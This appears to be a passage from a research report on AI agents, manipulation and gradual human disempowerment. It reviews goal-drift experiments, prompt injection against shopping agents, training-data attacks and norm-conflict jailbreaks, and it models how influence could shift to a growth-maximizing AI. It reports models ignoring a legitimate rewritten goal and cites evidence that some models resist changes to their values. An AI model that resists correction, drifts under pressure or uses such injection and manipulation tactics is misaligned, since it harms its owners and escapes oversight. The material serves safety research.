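S is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that fit the competing goal, and T is the total budget. An agent with $80 million in the right stocks and $20 million in the wrong ones scores 0.2. An agent that fully follows its assigned goal scores 0, and one that has fully switched to the competing goal scores 1. Because the score depends only on the current portfolio, an agent that moves its money back into the right stocks can return to 0.

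Every newer model showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit. The only model that drifted more was GPT-4o mini, which the researchers had kept from the earlier study.

The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more quarters. The system prompt still told them to maximize profit. Several models that had resisted every email now continued the weaker agent's mistake. In a third test, without any pressure, a user's message after the system prompt openly asked the models to pursue the opposite goal.

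| Model | Under pressure alone | After taking over the drifted record | When a user asked for the opposite goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Almost no drift | Returned to the assigned goal | Kept the assigned goal every time |
| Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Drifted further | Came next at keeping the assigned goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost no drift | Drifted further | Mostly obeyed the user |
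| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Almost no drift | Recognized the assigned goal but pursued it poorly | Mostly obeyed the user |

Passing one of these tests was a poor predictor of passing the others. Even GPT-5 mini struggled when the system prompt didn't explicitly say that the budget included stocks the fund already held. In a longer version, where the record included a change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero. Most of the others invested new money according to the current goal but failed to sell the old stocks.

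A rival could exploit this weakness wherever one agent continues another's work. If a company uses a cheap model for routine trading and a better one for difficult decisions, a rival that misleads the cheap model may also affect the better one.

Menon and colleagues also tested a legitimate change of goal, rewriting the system prompt to ask for lower emissions after the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This could equally be goal preservation or the habit of continuing a pattern. The version of Claude that reasons before it acts switched to the new goal, which fits habit better than goal preservation. An agent that ignores new instructions would protect a manipulated owner's money for a while, but it would also ignore her when she had good reason to change course.

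Inherited drift depended heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the researchers told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while dying patients and messages from administrators pushed them to treat the sickest first. Of the newer models that took over a queue after drift had occurred, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain the difference.

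### Appeals to an agent's trained values

While designing their emails, Arike and colleagues found that appeals to values that developers train into models worked better than blunt demands. For example, an email might say that the agent could help pension funds by earning more.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents. The system prompt imposed a constraint that conflicted with another value, as convenience may conflict with security. The agents broke the constraint more often when the pressure appealed to a safety-related value. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed its instructions strictly until it faced such pressure. GPT-5 mini, which had ignored the emails in the stock-trading simulation, drifted the most toward safety-related values. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

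A rival could not talk a pure growth maximizer out of its goal by raising concerns about pollution or privacy, because the system would care about these only as far as they affected its growth. But when a company tells one of today's models to maximize growth, the model still has many other trained values, and a rival can appeal to any of them.

Those values may also help keep a model's opinions stable. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed agents in simulated social networks, gave them starting opinions on policy questions, and measured their opinions over ten rounds. When one agent argued for a position, the others generally moved toward it. When two agents argued for opposite positions, the average opinion ended up much closer to the view the model gives when asked without context. Competing persuaders may therefore partly cancel each other out among AI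 agents, as they may among people. But the researchers had assigned these opinions, and no agent had to give up a task.

### Shopping among dishonest sellers

A seller can get a shopping agent's money without changing the agent's goal. Researchers at Microsoft built a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented restaurants or contractors (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). Each shopping agent had to find a business that met all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price. The researchers tested what happened when some of the businesses cheated.

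Some of the dishonest businesses claimed fake awards, invented satisfied customers, or spread fear about their competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands in text that the agent reads as information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the more aggressive prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. The two open models were also swayed by fake credentials and made-up popularity, which advertisers have long used on people.

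But the agents that resisted manipulation had another weakness. Every model favored the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. This does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but an agent can't know whether they are without comparing them. A rival could win such an agent's business by answering faster than everyone else, without lying or persuading.

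The agents also shopped worse because they had more choice. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% with GPT-4o.

All of these losses resemble the sale of the imaginary mine, because the shopping agent is still trying to find its customer a cheap dinner. They are evidence that today's agents make costly mistakes when manipulated, but not much evidence about whether the agents' goals change. Agents seem to face the same risk when they deal directly with each other. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that agents negotiating over meeting times reliably got the outcome they wanted by lying, while failed negotiations largely cancelled out the gains from persuasion and threats.

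### Whether a persuaded agent acts differently

An agent can change its stated views without changing its behavior. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their view on a controversial question, argued for the opposite view, and had them commit to it. They then gave the agents an unrelated task, writing code or researching a topic on the web. A comparison group had a neutral conversation with the same number of turns.

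The agents that had heard persuasive arguments spent 56% longer on web research than the comparison group (96 seconds versus 61) and visited 16% more sites. They also finished their coding faster. This suggests, as the researchers concluded, that persuasion on one subject can affect how an agent works on another.

But the longer research time may have had little to do with the agents' new opinions. Agents that had no earlier conversation took 83 seconds, closer to the persuasion group than to the neutral one. Agents that changed their view behaved much like those that heard the same kind of argument but kept their view. The kinds of agent that were easiest to persuade didn't show reliably larger changes in behavior either.

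An agent's stated view may not reflect a lasting conviction. GPT-4.1 nano, the small model behind the main results, changed its view and kept the new one through eight unrelated questions in 63% to 69% of trials that used a persuasive tactic, but also in 52% of trials that used none. However, Jeong and colleagues found that a belief could affect behavior when they wrote it into the agent's context just before the task. Agents told that they held the belief ran 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents told that they rejected it.

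None of this shows that someone can argue an agent out of its task. The stock-trading results are more promising for a rival, because there the agent's money actually moved.

### Attacks through training data

A rival could also try to change what a model learns, which would affect every later conversation. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière cites evidence that a few malicious examples in further training can bring back harmful behavior that developers had trained a model to avoid. Even harmless examples can sometimes do this. He takes this as a sign that the developers' training makes unwanted behavior harder to reach but doesn't remove it.

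This kind of attack is more like converting an owner than deceiving her, because the model no longer has its earlier goal to return to. It requires access to the training process or influence over the training data. A developer that keeps an old copy of the model can restore it, but only after noticing a problem. A change that affects the model's behavior only in rare situations could go unnoticed for a long time.

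### Losing to an amateur's trick

Go-playing systems show that a system can be very good at pursuing a fixed goal and still have serious blind spots. In 2022, researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The program won most of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. It had found a type of position that KataGo misjudged. In 2023, a strong amateur player learned the method and used it to beat a top Go system.

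By 2024, researchers had tried several defenses, including training the system against the attack and building it on a different kind of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat them.

KataGo was trying to win throughout, so its goal never changed. But Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove its own weaknesses, and even people who knew about one of KataGo's struggled to remove it. The attackers could also play against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and whatever beat one copy would beat the others. Nobody has that advantage against the foundation's founder. If a company ran a thousand copies of one model, an attack that worked on one would also work on the rest, so the copies would be much less independent of each other than the foundation's trustees.

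### Millière's case for human judgment

Millière argues that people are better than language models at resisting manipulation that exploits conflicts between norms. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms sometimes conflict. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it seems unhelpful, and the model may then do something harmful that it would normally refuse. Con artists use the same method on people. For example, a caller who claims to be a colleague with an urgent deadline makes an employee choose between helping a colleague and protecting confidential files.

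The employee can think about which duty matters more in this case. She might ask what would happen if she refused, or look for a safer way to help. Philosophers distinguish between a duty that counts in favor of an action and what a person ought to do after weighing everything. Millière thinks people can reason from the first to the second, whereas training on human preferences only teaches a model to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of request. When two of these learned responses conflict, which one the model gives depends on the wording of the request.

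He grants that people often fail to deliberate, especially when they are rushed, distracted or upset. That is a large concession here, because a rival can choose when to approach an owner and can make the matter seem urgent. His comparison also covers only conflicts between norms, and it doesn't explain why people shifted by 13 points after a calm, unhurried conversation about policy.

Millière found that DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, could note a safety concern in its reasoning and then produce the harmful answer anyway. This suggests that written reasoning doesn't guarantee the ability he says is missing. Menon and colleagues found a similar gap between recognizing the right goal and acting on it. But in their experiments reasoning models generally resisted inherited drift better than standard ones, and GPT-5.1 recovered every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's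 performance in the simulated market also suggests that some newer models can reliably resist familiar tricks. Millière describes a real weakness, but the later evidence gives less support to his view that it is fundamental to current methods.

### Will stronger systems close the gaps?

The trend in the stock-trading simulation suggests that AI systems will get better at keeping their goals. In 2025, Arike and colleagues found some goal drift in every model they tested, and within about a year most newer models had almost none under the same kind of pressure. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep improving this, since few customers want a purchasing agent that any seller can redirect. There are also early signs of goal preservation in experiments cited by Arike and colleagues, where models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

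However, part of this improvement may reflect an easy test. Arike and colleagues warned against using their simulation to compare future models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the messages that applied the pressure, and Menon and colleagues reused them with minor changes, so newer agents were resisting an older persuader. A real rival would use the best persuader it could get and train it against the agent it wanted to influence.

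More capable models weren't always more resistant, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted further than the smaller models in their families when the system prompt stated the profit goal without a reminder, and every model in the simulated market favored the first offer. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction, which gives developers a reason not to maximize that resistance.

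The goal-drift experiments cover models released up to late 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Newer models may well resist the old messages and the inherited records. To find out whether they resist manipulation in general, researchers would have to test them against attackers that have improved as much as the models have.

Present agents have one advantage over a human owner in that their drift is often easy to undo. When a misleading record has led an agent astray, someone can start a fresh copy with the original instructions, which nobody can do for the retired engineer. But the person who restarts the agent has to notice the drift and want to correct it.

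For now, a rival has more ways to manipulate a company's growth-seeking agent than a human owner acting alone. It can persuade the people who write the agent's instructions, or it can manipulate the agent directly. The idea that growth maximizers are much harder to manipulate than human owners is false of the systems tested so far, but it could become true of later systems that hold their goals more firmly and no longer take instructions from anyone.

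## How much influence could change hands without economic competition

People can still talk today's AI agents out of their goals, but a later growth maximizer might be immune. Suppose one exists, nobody can change its values, and its resources grow no faster than anyone else's. It could then gain influence relative to people only by persuading them. The models below, which are this report's own and use invented rates, illustrate how successful its persuasion would have to be to matter.

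### One percent a year

People start with 99% of the world's influence and the maximizer starts with 1%. Each year the maximizer converts a fraction h of whatever influence people still hold, and none of it returns. After t years, the human share is

H(t) = 0.99 × e^(−ht)

where e is about 2.718. If h is 1%, the human share falls to about 60% after 50 years, and people lose their majority after 68. If h is 0.1%, they still have about 94% after 50 years and keep their majority for almost seven centuries.

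Losing a fraction h of its wealth each year slows the coalition's growth by h. If its resources would have grown by 5% a year and h is 1%, they grow by 4%. But its share of the total falls much faster than it would from slower growth alone, because everything it loses goes to the maximizer. If the coalition grew one percentage point more slowly but gave the maximizer nothing, it would still hold 98.4% of the total after 50 years. For growth alone to reduce its share to 60% in that time, the maximizer would have to outgrow it by more than eight percentage points a year.

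A constant h is therefore a strong assumption. If h is 1%, the maximizer wins almost 1% of the world's influence in its first year, which doubles its size.

### When people change back

Some converts will change their minds. If a fraction r of the influence on the maximizer's side returns each year, people lose hH and regain r(1 − H), where H is the human share. The share stops changing when these are equal, which gives

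H = r / (h + r)

With h at 1% and r at 0.5%, people's share slowly approaches one third. If they start with 99%, they have 64% left after 50 years and 48% after 100. The starting share doesn't affect where they end up, so a coalition that starts with 99% is no safer in the very long run than one that starts with 60%. To keep 99% permanently, people would need r to be 99 times h, because their share would be 99 times the rival's.

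*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses an equation of the same form to describe one person's reliance on an AI adviser, meaning the share of her behavior that follows its advice. Each message can increase her reliance by a fraction η of the remainder, and her reliance fades at a rate δ. If both rates stay constant, it settles at η/(η + δ).

In Oberman's model, an adviser rewarded for approval builds reliance only if it is patient enough and the relationship lasts long enough. In his worked example, the best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. If rivals reason this way, h depends partly on how long they expect to keep access to an owner. The paper is a mathematical argument without data on real people, and it doesn't model changes in what a person wants, which Oberman left to future work.

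The return rate also applies only to people who still control their wealth. A convert who has kept her fortune can change her mind about how to use it, but if she has given it to the maximizer, by assumption nobody can persuade the maximizer to return it.

### A rival that has to start small

A rival with 1% of the world's resources can't try to win over everyone at once. In a more realistic model, its success depends on its size, and the human share, H, falls by k × H × (1 − H) a year. The rival gains little at first because it is small, and little at the end because few people are left to convert. Its share follows a logistic curve, the same S-shape that describes an infection spreading through a population. Conversion has exactly the same effect as a growth advantage of k for the rival.

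| Assumption | Human share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1%, no returns | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| h = 1%, no returns | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| h = 1%, r = 0.5% | 90% | 64% | 48% |
| Depends on the rival's size, k = 1% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Depends on the rival's size, k = 10% | 97% | 40% | Under 1% |

With k at 10%, the maximizer's side takes 24 years to grow from 1% to 10%, and only another 22 to reach half. But if converts who kept their resources change back at twice the rate k, it never gets much beyond 2%.

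The model also shows how much the maximizer gains from being impossible to persuade. Suppose that k is 10%, that people win converts back as skillfully as the maximizer's side wins people over, and that converts keep their own resources. The two flows cancel out, except that the maximizer's original 1% keeps persuading people and can't be won over. The coalition loses 0.1% a year and still has 94% after 50 years. If converts instead hand everything to the maximizer, the coalition is down to 40% by then. Because the maximizer can't be persuaded, people lose about five points in the first case and almost 60 in the second, so preventing irreversible transfers matters more than preventing every change of mind.

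### Nobody has measured h

No study has measured h, k or r. To estimate h, researchers would have to multiply three quantities: the share of human influence held by the owners a rival reaches each year, the chance that it permanently changes what an owner wants, and the share of that owner's resources it then gains. If a rival reached the owners of a fifth of all human influence, permanently converted one in a hundred, and gained half of what those converts controlled, h would be 0.1%. h would be 1% if the rival reached every owner every year, permanently converted one in a hundred, and gained everything they controlled.

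The persuasion experiments don't supply these figures. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, which had mostly reverted ten months later, and gifts of at most £1. The evidence is compatible with an h of either 0.001% or 1%.

The growth of Church landholding in medieval England is a rough comparison. Missionaries from Rome arrived in Kent in 597, and kings and nobles began giving land to the Church, often in return for prayers for their souls. By the Domesday survey of 1086, the Church held about a quarter of England's land by value. Going from almost nothing to a quarter in 489 years requires a net h of about 0.06% a year. At that rate, the coalition in the first model would still have 96% after 50 years.

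Like the maximizer, the Church never died and rarely gave land back. But it was made up of people, who could themselves be persuaded, and many donors got something they sincerely wanted. Some gifts were also political. The estimate leaves out land that the Church gained and then lost, and we can't infer much from it about a persuader that can talk to everyone at once.

The English crown eventually stopped the transfers. A statute of 1279 banned gifts of land to the Church without permission, partly because lords lost the payments they collected when a landholder died. In the late 1530s, Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their land. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that printing had allowed the Reformation's ideas to spread widely. Persuasion against the Church may therefore have helped, but Henry also wanted the money and had the power to take it.

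Addiction can transfer wealth too. By the 1830s, British merchants were selling so much Indian opium in China that silver was flowing out of the country. After a Chinese official destroyed about 20,000 chests of opium in 1839, Britain went to war. The trade moved a great deal of money, but the buyers didn't hand over control of their government, and Britain, the smaller side, won through military force.

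### A few owners who matter most

Using a single rate h assumes that influence is spread across millions of identical people. Suppose instead that only a tenth of human influence belongs to people a rival could ever convert, and that the rival gains 10% of what remains of that tenth each year. The average rate still starts at 1%, but the human share levels off at about 89%. With a constant rate of 1%, it would fall to 60% after 50 years and keep falling. A rival's early successes may therefore be a poor guide to how much influence it can eventually gain.

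Concentrated ownership makes the outcome less predictable. If ten people split the coalition's 99% equally, and each has a 1% chance each year of converting, the expected human share after 50 years is 60%. But there is a 35% chance that the coalition has lost its majority by then, compared with almost none if a million people decide independently. A rival would also start with the people who control the most and are easiest to reach, rather than choose targets at random.

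When votes decide who has control, persuading a few voters can have a large effect. Suppose that owners with 51% of the shares in a $100 billion company want it to serve human ends, while the other 49% want growth at any cost. A rival that converts the holders of two percentage points, worth $2 billion, can redirect the whole company. Elections can work the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the campaign that shifts opinion most effectively can win a close election. Rules that require more than a simple majority make it harder to gain control by converting a few voters.

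A maximizer with 1% of the vote can't come close to outvoting a coalition with 99%, so it gains more by dividing the coalition. If the coalition splits into two halves of 49.5%, the maximizer's 1% decides every vote on which the halves disagree. It can offer its support to whichever half promises it more computers, without changing anyone's values.

A lasting split also means that Taylor's theorem protects neither half, because each falls just short of the 50% needed for any guarantee above zero. In practice, neither half is likely to end up with nothing, and each could copy many of the maximizer's methods. But they might use much of what they have to fight each other.

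### Persuading people back

The coalition can also pay for persuasion, and it has 99 times the rival's resources. That advantage matters less once both sides can afford the best AI persuader, because an owner has limited time to listen. The rival can also choose whom to approach, while the coalition has to protect everyone. Winning people back to subtle values may be harder than converting them to simple ones, and someone who has come to value growth may tell her AI to block the coalition's messages.

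The influence that people win back also matters. Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual decline, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe feedback that makes the risks worse but ignore feedback that would slow them. People interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. They may also show reactance, a drive to restore a freedom that they feel someone is taking away. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and the rural workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. His present-day examples are hunger strikes against AI development and the screenwriters' strike for rules on its use.

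This is good evidence that r is greater than zero, but not that it is large. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he uses his historical cases as illustrations without estimating how strong a backlash would be. Reactance also depends on noticing a threat to one's freedom, and an owner charmed by a companion may not notice the threat.

Backlash could also divide the coalition. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, opposing movements that want to restrict it. A rival could supply both sides with arguments and gain from the conflict, whichever side it agreed with.

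### Erosion without an attacker

People could also lose influence without any rival trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces human workers, officials and artists, that need weakens. The conference version of the paper, *Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025), adds that the changes could reinforce one another. Economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and cultural change alters how people vote and what they buy.

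In their account of culture, AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and talk to, and some of it exploits psychological weaknesses. Until now, a culture that left people unable to work also damaged the economy that supported it. If AI does the work, harmful ideas can spread without doing that damage. In politics, officials come to rely on AI to decide which laws to pass and how to write them. The state needs its citizens less, and AI-run security forces could help it survive a revolt.

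*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the starting point, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It argues that social media algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections. The work it cites for this is from 2014 and can't show what happened in the following decade.

Only the cultural part of this account bears on whether influence can move without economic competition, since what people want can change while they remain as rich as before. The argument about the state depends on AI displacing human labor. Sharma and colleagues also describe competition, which they expect to come first from teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could do well economically if they work better than people alone, even if they no longer express their human members' values.

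*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes even the cultural part. If AI invests on people's behalf, people can keep most of the money and so decide which culture gets funded. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will copy those who flourish. In the model, this copying would raise r.

The argument works better for addiction than for conversion. A man who spends all day with a companion app may well look like a warning to others. But an owner who devotes her fortune to growth may get richer and more admired, so people who copy the successful could spread her values faster. Defenders of the gradual scenario also reply that culture shapes what customers want, and that people with almost no money already influence very rich people through social media.

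The notes also discuss whether the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control. If alignment is solved, these people can have honest, superintelligent advisers to warn them that this is happening, and they are few enough to agree on a response. Humans as a group could therefore lose much of their influence while some people remain powerful. One guess in the notes is that disempowerment of *all* humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

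A small number of leaders is easier to coordinate, but a persuader also has fewer people to win over. Leaders also don't always want honest advice. In the most favorable version of the gradual scenario in the notes, people adopt beliefs that justify letting AIs pursue worthless projects, and choose assistants that play down the danger. Those who keep investing for the long term become a shrinking minority.

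Even without any such change in beliefs, people may have less influence over the distant future than their wealth suggests. Christiano pointed out that if an AI with 1% of the wealth spends all of it on the long run and people spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI could have about 10% of the influence. He considered this a one-time loss, which a majority might partly recover by taxing savers.

He also thought changes in values between generations were the most important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. He worried much less about these changes than about other kinds of drift, because each generation has given way to the next and later ones might be wiser. Estimating h would require separating these changes from those that a rival caused.

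### Stopping a minority

Christiano ended his post by noting that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful, which is a stronger defense than copying or counter-persuasion. The coalition could ban the maximizer's companion apps, block transfers to it, or take away its computers. If h is 1% and the coalition stops conversion completely after ten years, it keeps about 90%. If conversion depends on the rival's size, with k at 10%, the coalition has about seven years before the rival reaches 2% and 24 before it reaches 10%.

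A slow start is a large advantage for the majority, and gradual change gives people a chance to study the problem while they can still act. But if converts keep their fortunes, ownership records will not show the change. The coalition would need to track what resources are used for, and an owner whose values have changed may not want to report it.

The majority also has to stay united enough to act. By the time the rival's side holds 10%, some converts may sit on the committee that decides whether to stop the rival. If that committee needs 90% support, one more convert could block a ban. A lower threshold makes action easier, but it also lets a smaller group use the coalition's power against its own members. A rival that wins over the coalition's leaders could then use that power to suppress any values it dislikes.

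## Deciding what counts as manipulation and testing for it

A coalition that wants to stop rivals from manipulating owners has to decide which kinds of influence count as manipulation. Rivals will use any method that too narrow a definition leaves out, but too broad a definition lets whoever enforces it suppress any unwelcome argument by calling it manipulation. An owner's AI faces the same choice whenever it decides whether to warn her about a message.

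### Forty true facts

Suppose the foundation's founder asks an AI adviser what to do with her endowment, and the adviser is trying to get her to put everything into growth for its own sake. It tells her forty true facts about economic growth, such as how far it has reduced child deaths, and leaves out everything that counts against making growth her only goal. By the end she has changed her mind. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI made about forty claims per conversation on average.

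Philosophers would disagree about whether this is manipulation. One influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. The founder can see every fact, but she doesn't know how the adviser chose them. On this view, the adviser manipulates her if she thinks it is neutral, but not if it told her at the start that it would argue for growth. But telling her might make little difference to the result, since Lin and colleagues' chatbots persuaded people who knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

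Some manipulation is visible to its target. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists tactics such as constant nagging and threatening to sulk. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and lets people reflect on them. The forty facts look like rational persuasion, because the adviser needs the founder to reason from them. But the researchers also expect rational persuasion to be open about its goals, and the adviser's goal may be secret. Some manipulation relies on people's reason, as when a politician fills his speeches with biblical references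 so that religious voters will conclude he is like them.

If manipulation means exploiting a weakness, whether the founder was manipulated depends on why the facts persuaded her. Each fact may have given her a real reason to change her mind, or the length of the list may have impressed her. Researchers don't yet know which explains AI's success, so this definition doesn't settle the case.

Philosophers have also described manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator believes are norms of belief, desire or emotion. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Robert Noggle's version the most significant influencer-focused definition. By this definition, if the adviser regards ignoring the other side as bad reasoning and gets the founder to do it anyway, it has tricked her. But a fanatic who sincerely believes that growth is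 the only sensible goal could tell her the same forty facts without tricking her. An AI rewarded in training only for changing minds may have no view about good reasoning. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that counterexamples seriously undermine the accounts based on hidden influence and bypassing reason, and that the trickery account also fails in the cases that matter most.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

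In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) described four features that a definition of manipulation might include, but did not settle on one definition. They also looked for ways to measure each feature in an AI.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. The founder's adviser has this incentive if its trainers rewarded it for converting owners. Having the incentive doesn't prove that the adviser acted on it, and an AI without it can still manipulate people by imitating manipulative text from the internet.

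An AI intends to influence someone, in this sense, if its behavior makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how that influence serves an objective. This doesn't require a human-like mind. One way to test for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the AI adapts. For example, an investigator could have copies of the adviser talk to simulated founders who respond to different kinds of evidence. If the adviser keeps switching to whatever moves each founder toward growth, intent is a reasonable explanation. If it recites the same forty facts to everyone, it may only be repeating a pattern.

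Covertness is how unaware a person is of the ways the AI is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues thought manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced. Nagging fits neither description well. They also found it hard to say what a person has to be unaware of. The founder, for example, may know that she is talking to an AI but not who trained it or why.

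Harm is the reason to care about the other three, and true statements can cause it. In the researchers' example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent plane crashes. The founder's forty facts could harm her in the same way, by misleading her even though they are all true.

A defender can work on these features separately without settling the definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues expected that changing a system's incentives could keep it from learning to manipulate, and that more openness about how it works would help people decide whether to use it. Neither step requires deciding whether the forty facts were manipulation, though it is harder to decide whether they harmed her.

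### Harmed compared with what?

Under a common definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this to the founder requires a baseline, a description of what would have happened without the action. The simplest baseline is the founder as she was before the conversation, but people's views and values change all the time, so every change would look like damage, including what she learns from the news.

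Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how a person would have changed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows what "without the AI" should mean. For a social media feed, it could mean showing posts at random, showing the newest first, using a competitor's feed, or using none. The founder might have asked her accountant, another chatbot or nobody, and each choice might have led her to a different view. She could also have changed for the worse without the AI. If she was already being drawn into a cult, an AI that did nothing to alter her course would get a perfect score.

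Some researchers avoid choosing a baseline by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. But that definition would count an AI tutor as manipulative, because its purpose is to change what students believe about mathematics.

### Bob, Derek and eight ways to choose

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what an AI should aim for if it can change what people want. Standard methods score the AI's actions with one fixed reward function, which stands for a person's preferences. In their model, the reward function R_θ depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, and the AI's actions can change θ. The AI influences someone if

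P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

Here π is the AI's way of choosing actions, π_noop is a policy of always doing nothing, and H is the number of steps. So the AI has influenced a person if her states of mind are likely to follow a different path than they would if it did nothing. The formula doesn't measure whether the influence is good.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. If an AI adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third, so the AI converts him.

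Going by what Bob wanted at the start has problems too. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later happens to lose interest, an AI that follows this rule will lead him back to conspiracy theories. A different problem appears in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it while he is miserable.

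Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible aims and found a case where each goes wrong.

| Whose preferences the AI serves | How this goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It converts Bob, because he will soon enjoy the result |
| The person's at the end | It converts Bob even sooner, because his earlier objections don't count |
| The person's at the start | It keeps people from changing their minds and makes Derek miserable |
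| Those the person would have had without the AI | It can't help people improve on that path, and it still makes Derek miserable |
| The person's at each moment, as long as the AI doesn't change them | It can often do nothing at all |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | It shows clickbait, which people click on and later resent |
| Those of one "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose that version, and Derek's problem can still arise |
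| Those of every version the person might become | In Bob's case, only doing nothing is acceptable |

The last aim requires every possible version of the person to find the AI's behavior at least as good as inaction. The case of the retired engineer who came to love complexity fails this test because his earlier self would have objected, but the cases of many people who have changed for the better would fail it too. The researchers noted that a different story can make the influence in Bob's case seem desirable without changing the mathematics. If the AI introduces a boy to the piano, and he hates the first lesson but loves every later one, most people will be glad it did.

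These examples are deliberately simple, but one counterexample is enough to show that a rule can fail. In the model, the AI already knows exactly what each version of a person would want, so better data would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues were still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

Requiring every version of a person to agree would make an AI nearly useless, but disagreement between those versions could work well as an alarm. If a founder would have been appalled a year ago by what she wants today, somebody should find out how she changed before her AI moves $10 billion.

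### Four questions about a change of mind

That investigation might start by asking whether the founder would have accepted the influence if she had known how it worked. Suppose her accountant shows her that the adviser picked its forty facts from a list of four hundred, half of which pointed the other way. If she feels cheated, she has good reason to reconsider. But the retired engineer might not change his mind after learning how he was persuaded. An owner might also reject a sound argument because she dislikes how carefully someone rehearsed it.

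Asking people whether an AI covertly influenced them is unreliable too. Carroll and colleagues warned that people may misunderstand how the AI works, and that the question itself can prompt them to say yes. People also often fail to notice false claims. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead tests whether an interface that discloses a chatbot's manipulative tactics during a conversation can counter their effect on people's beliefs.

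The founder could also hear the best opposing case. This is probably the most useful check on the forty facts, which would pass fact-checking because their only fault is what they leave out. But a skilled opponent can talk people out of true beliefs as well as false ones, so the result depends partly on which side has the better persuader. The founder's preferences on reflection would be a better guide than whichever side spoke last, but nobody can observe them directly.

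Waiting before acting takes less work. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of AI's effect on people's views had faded after ten months, so an owner who waited that long might well have gone back to her earlier view. But fading doesn't show that the influence was manipulative, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. A view that lasts isn't necessarily sound either, since a rival may have converted her lastingly or may keep renewing a weaker effect through regular access to her.

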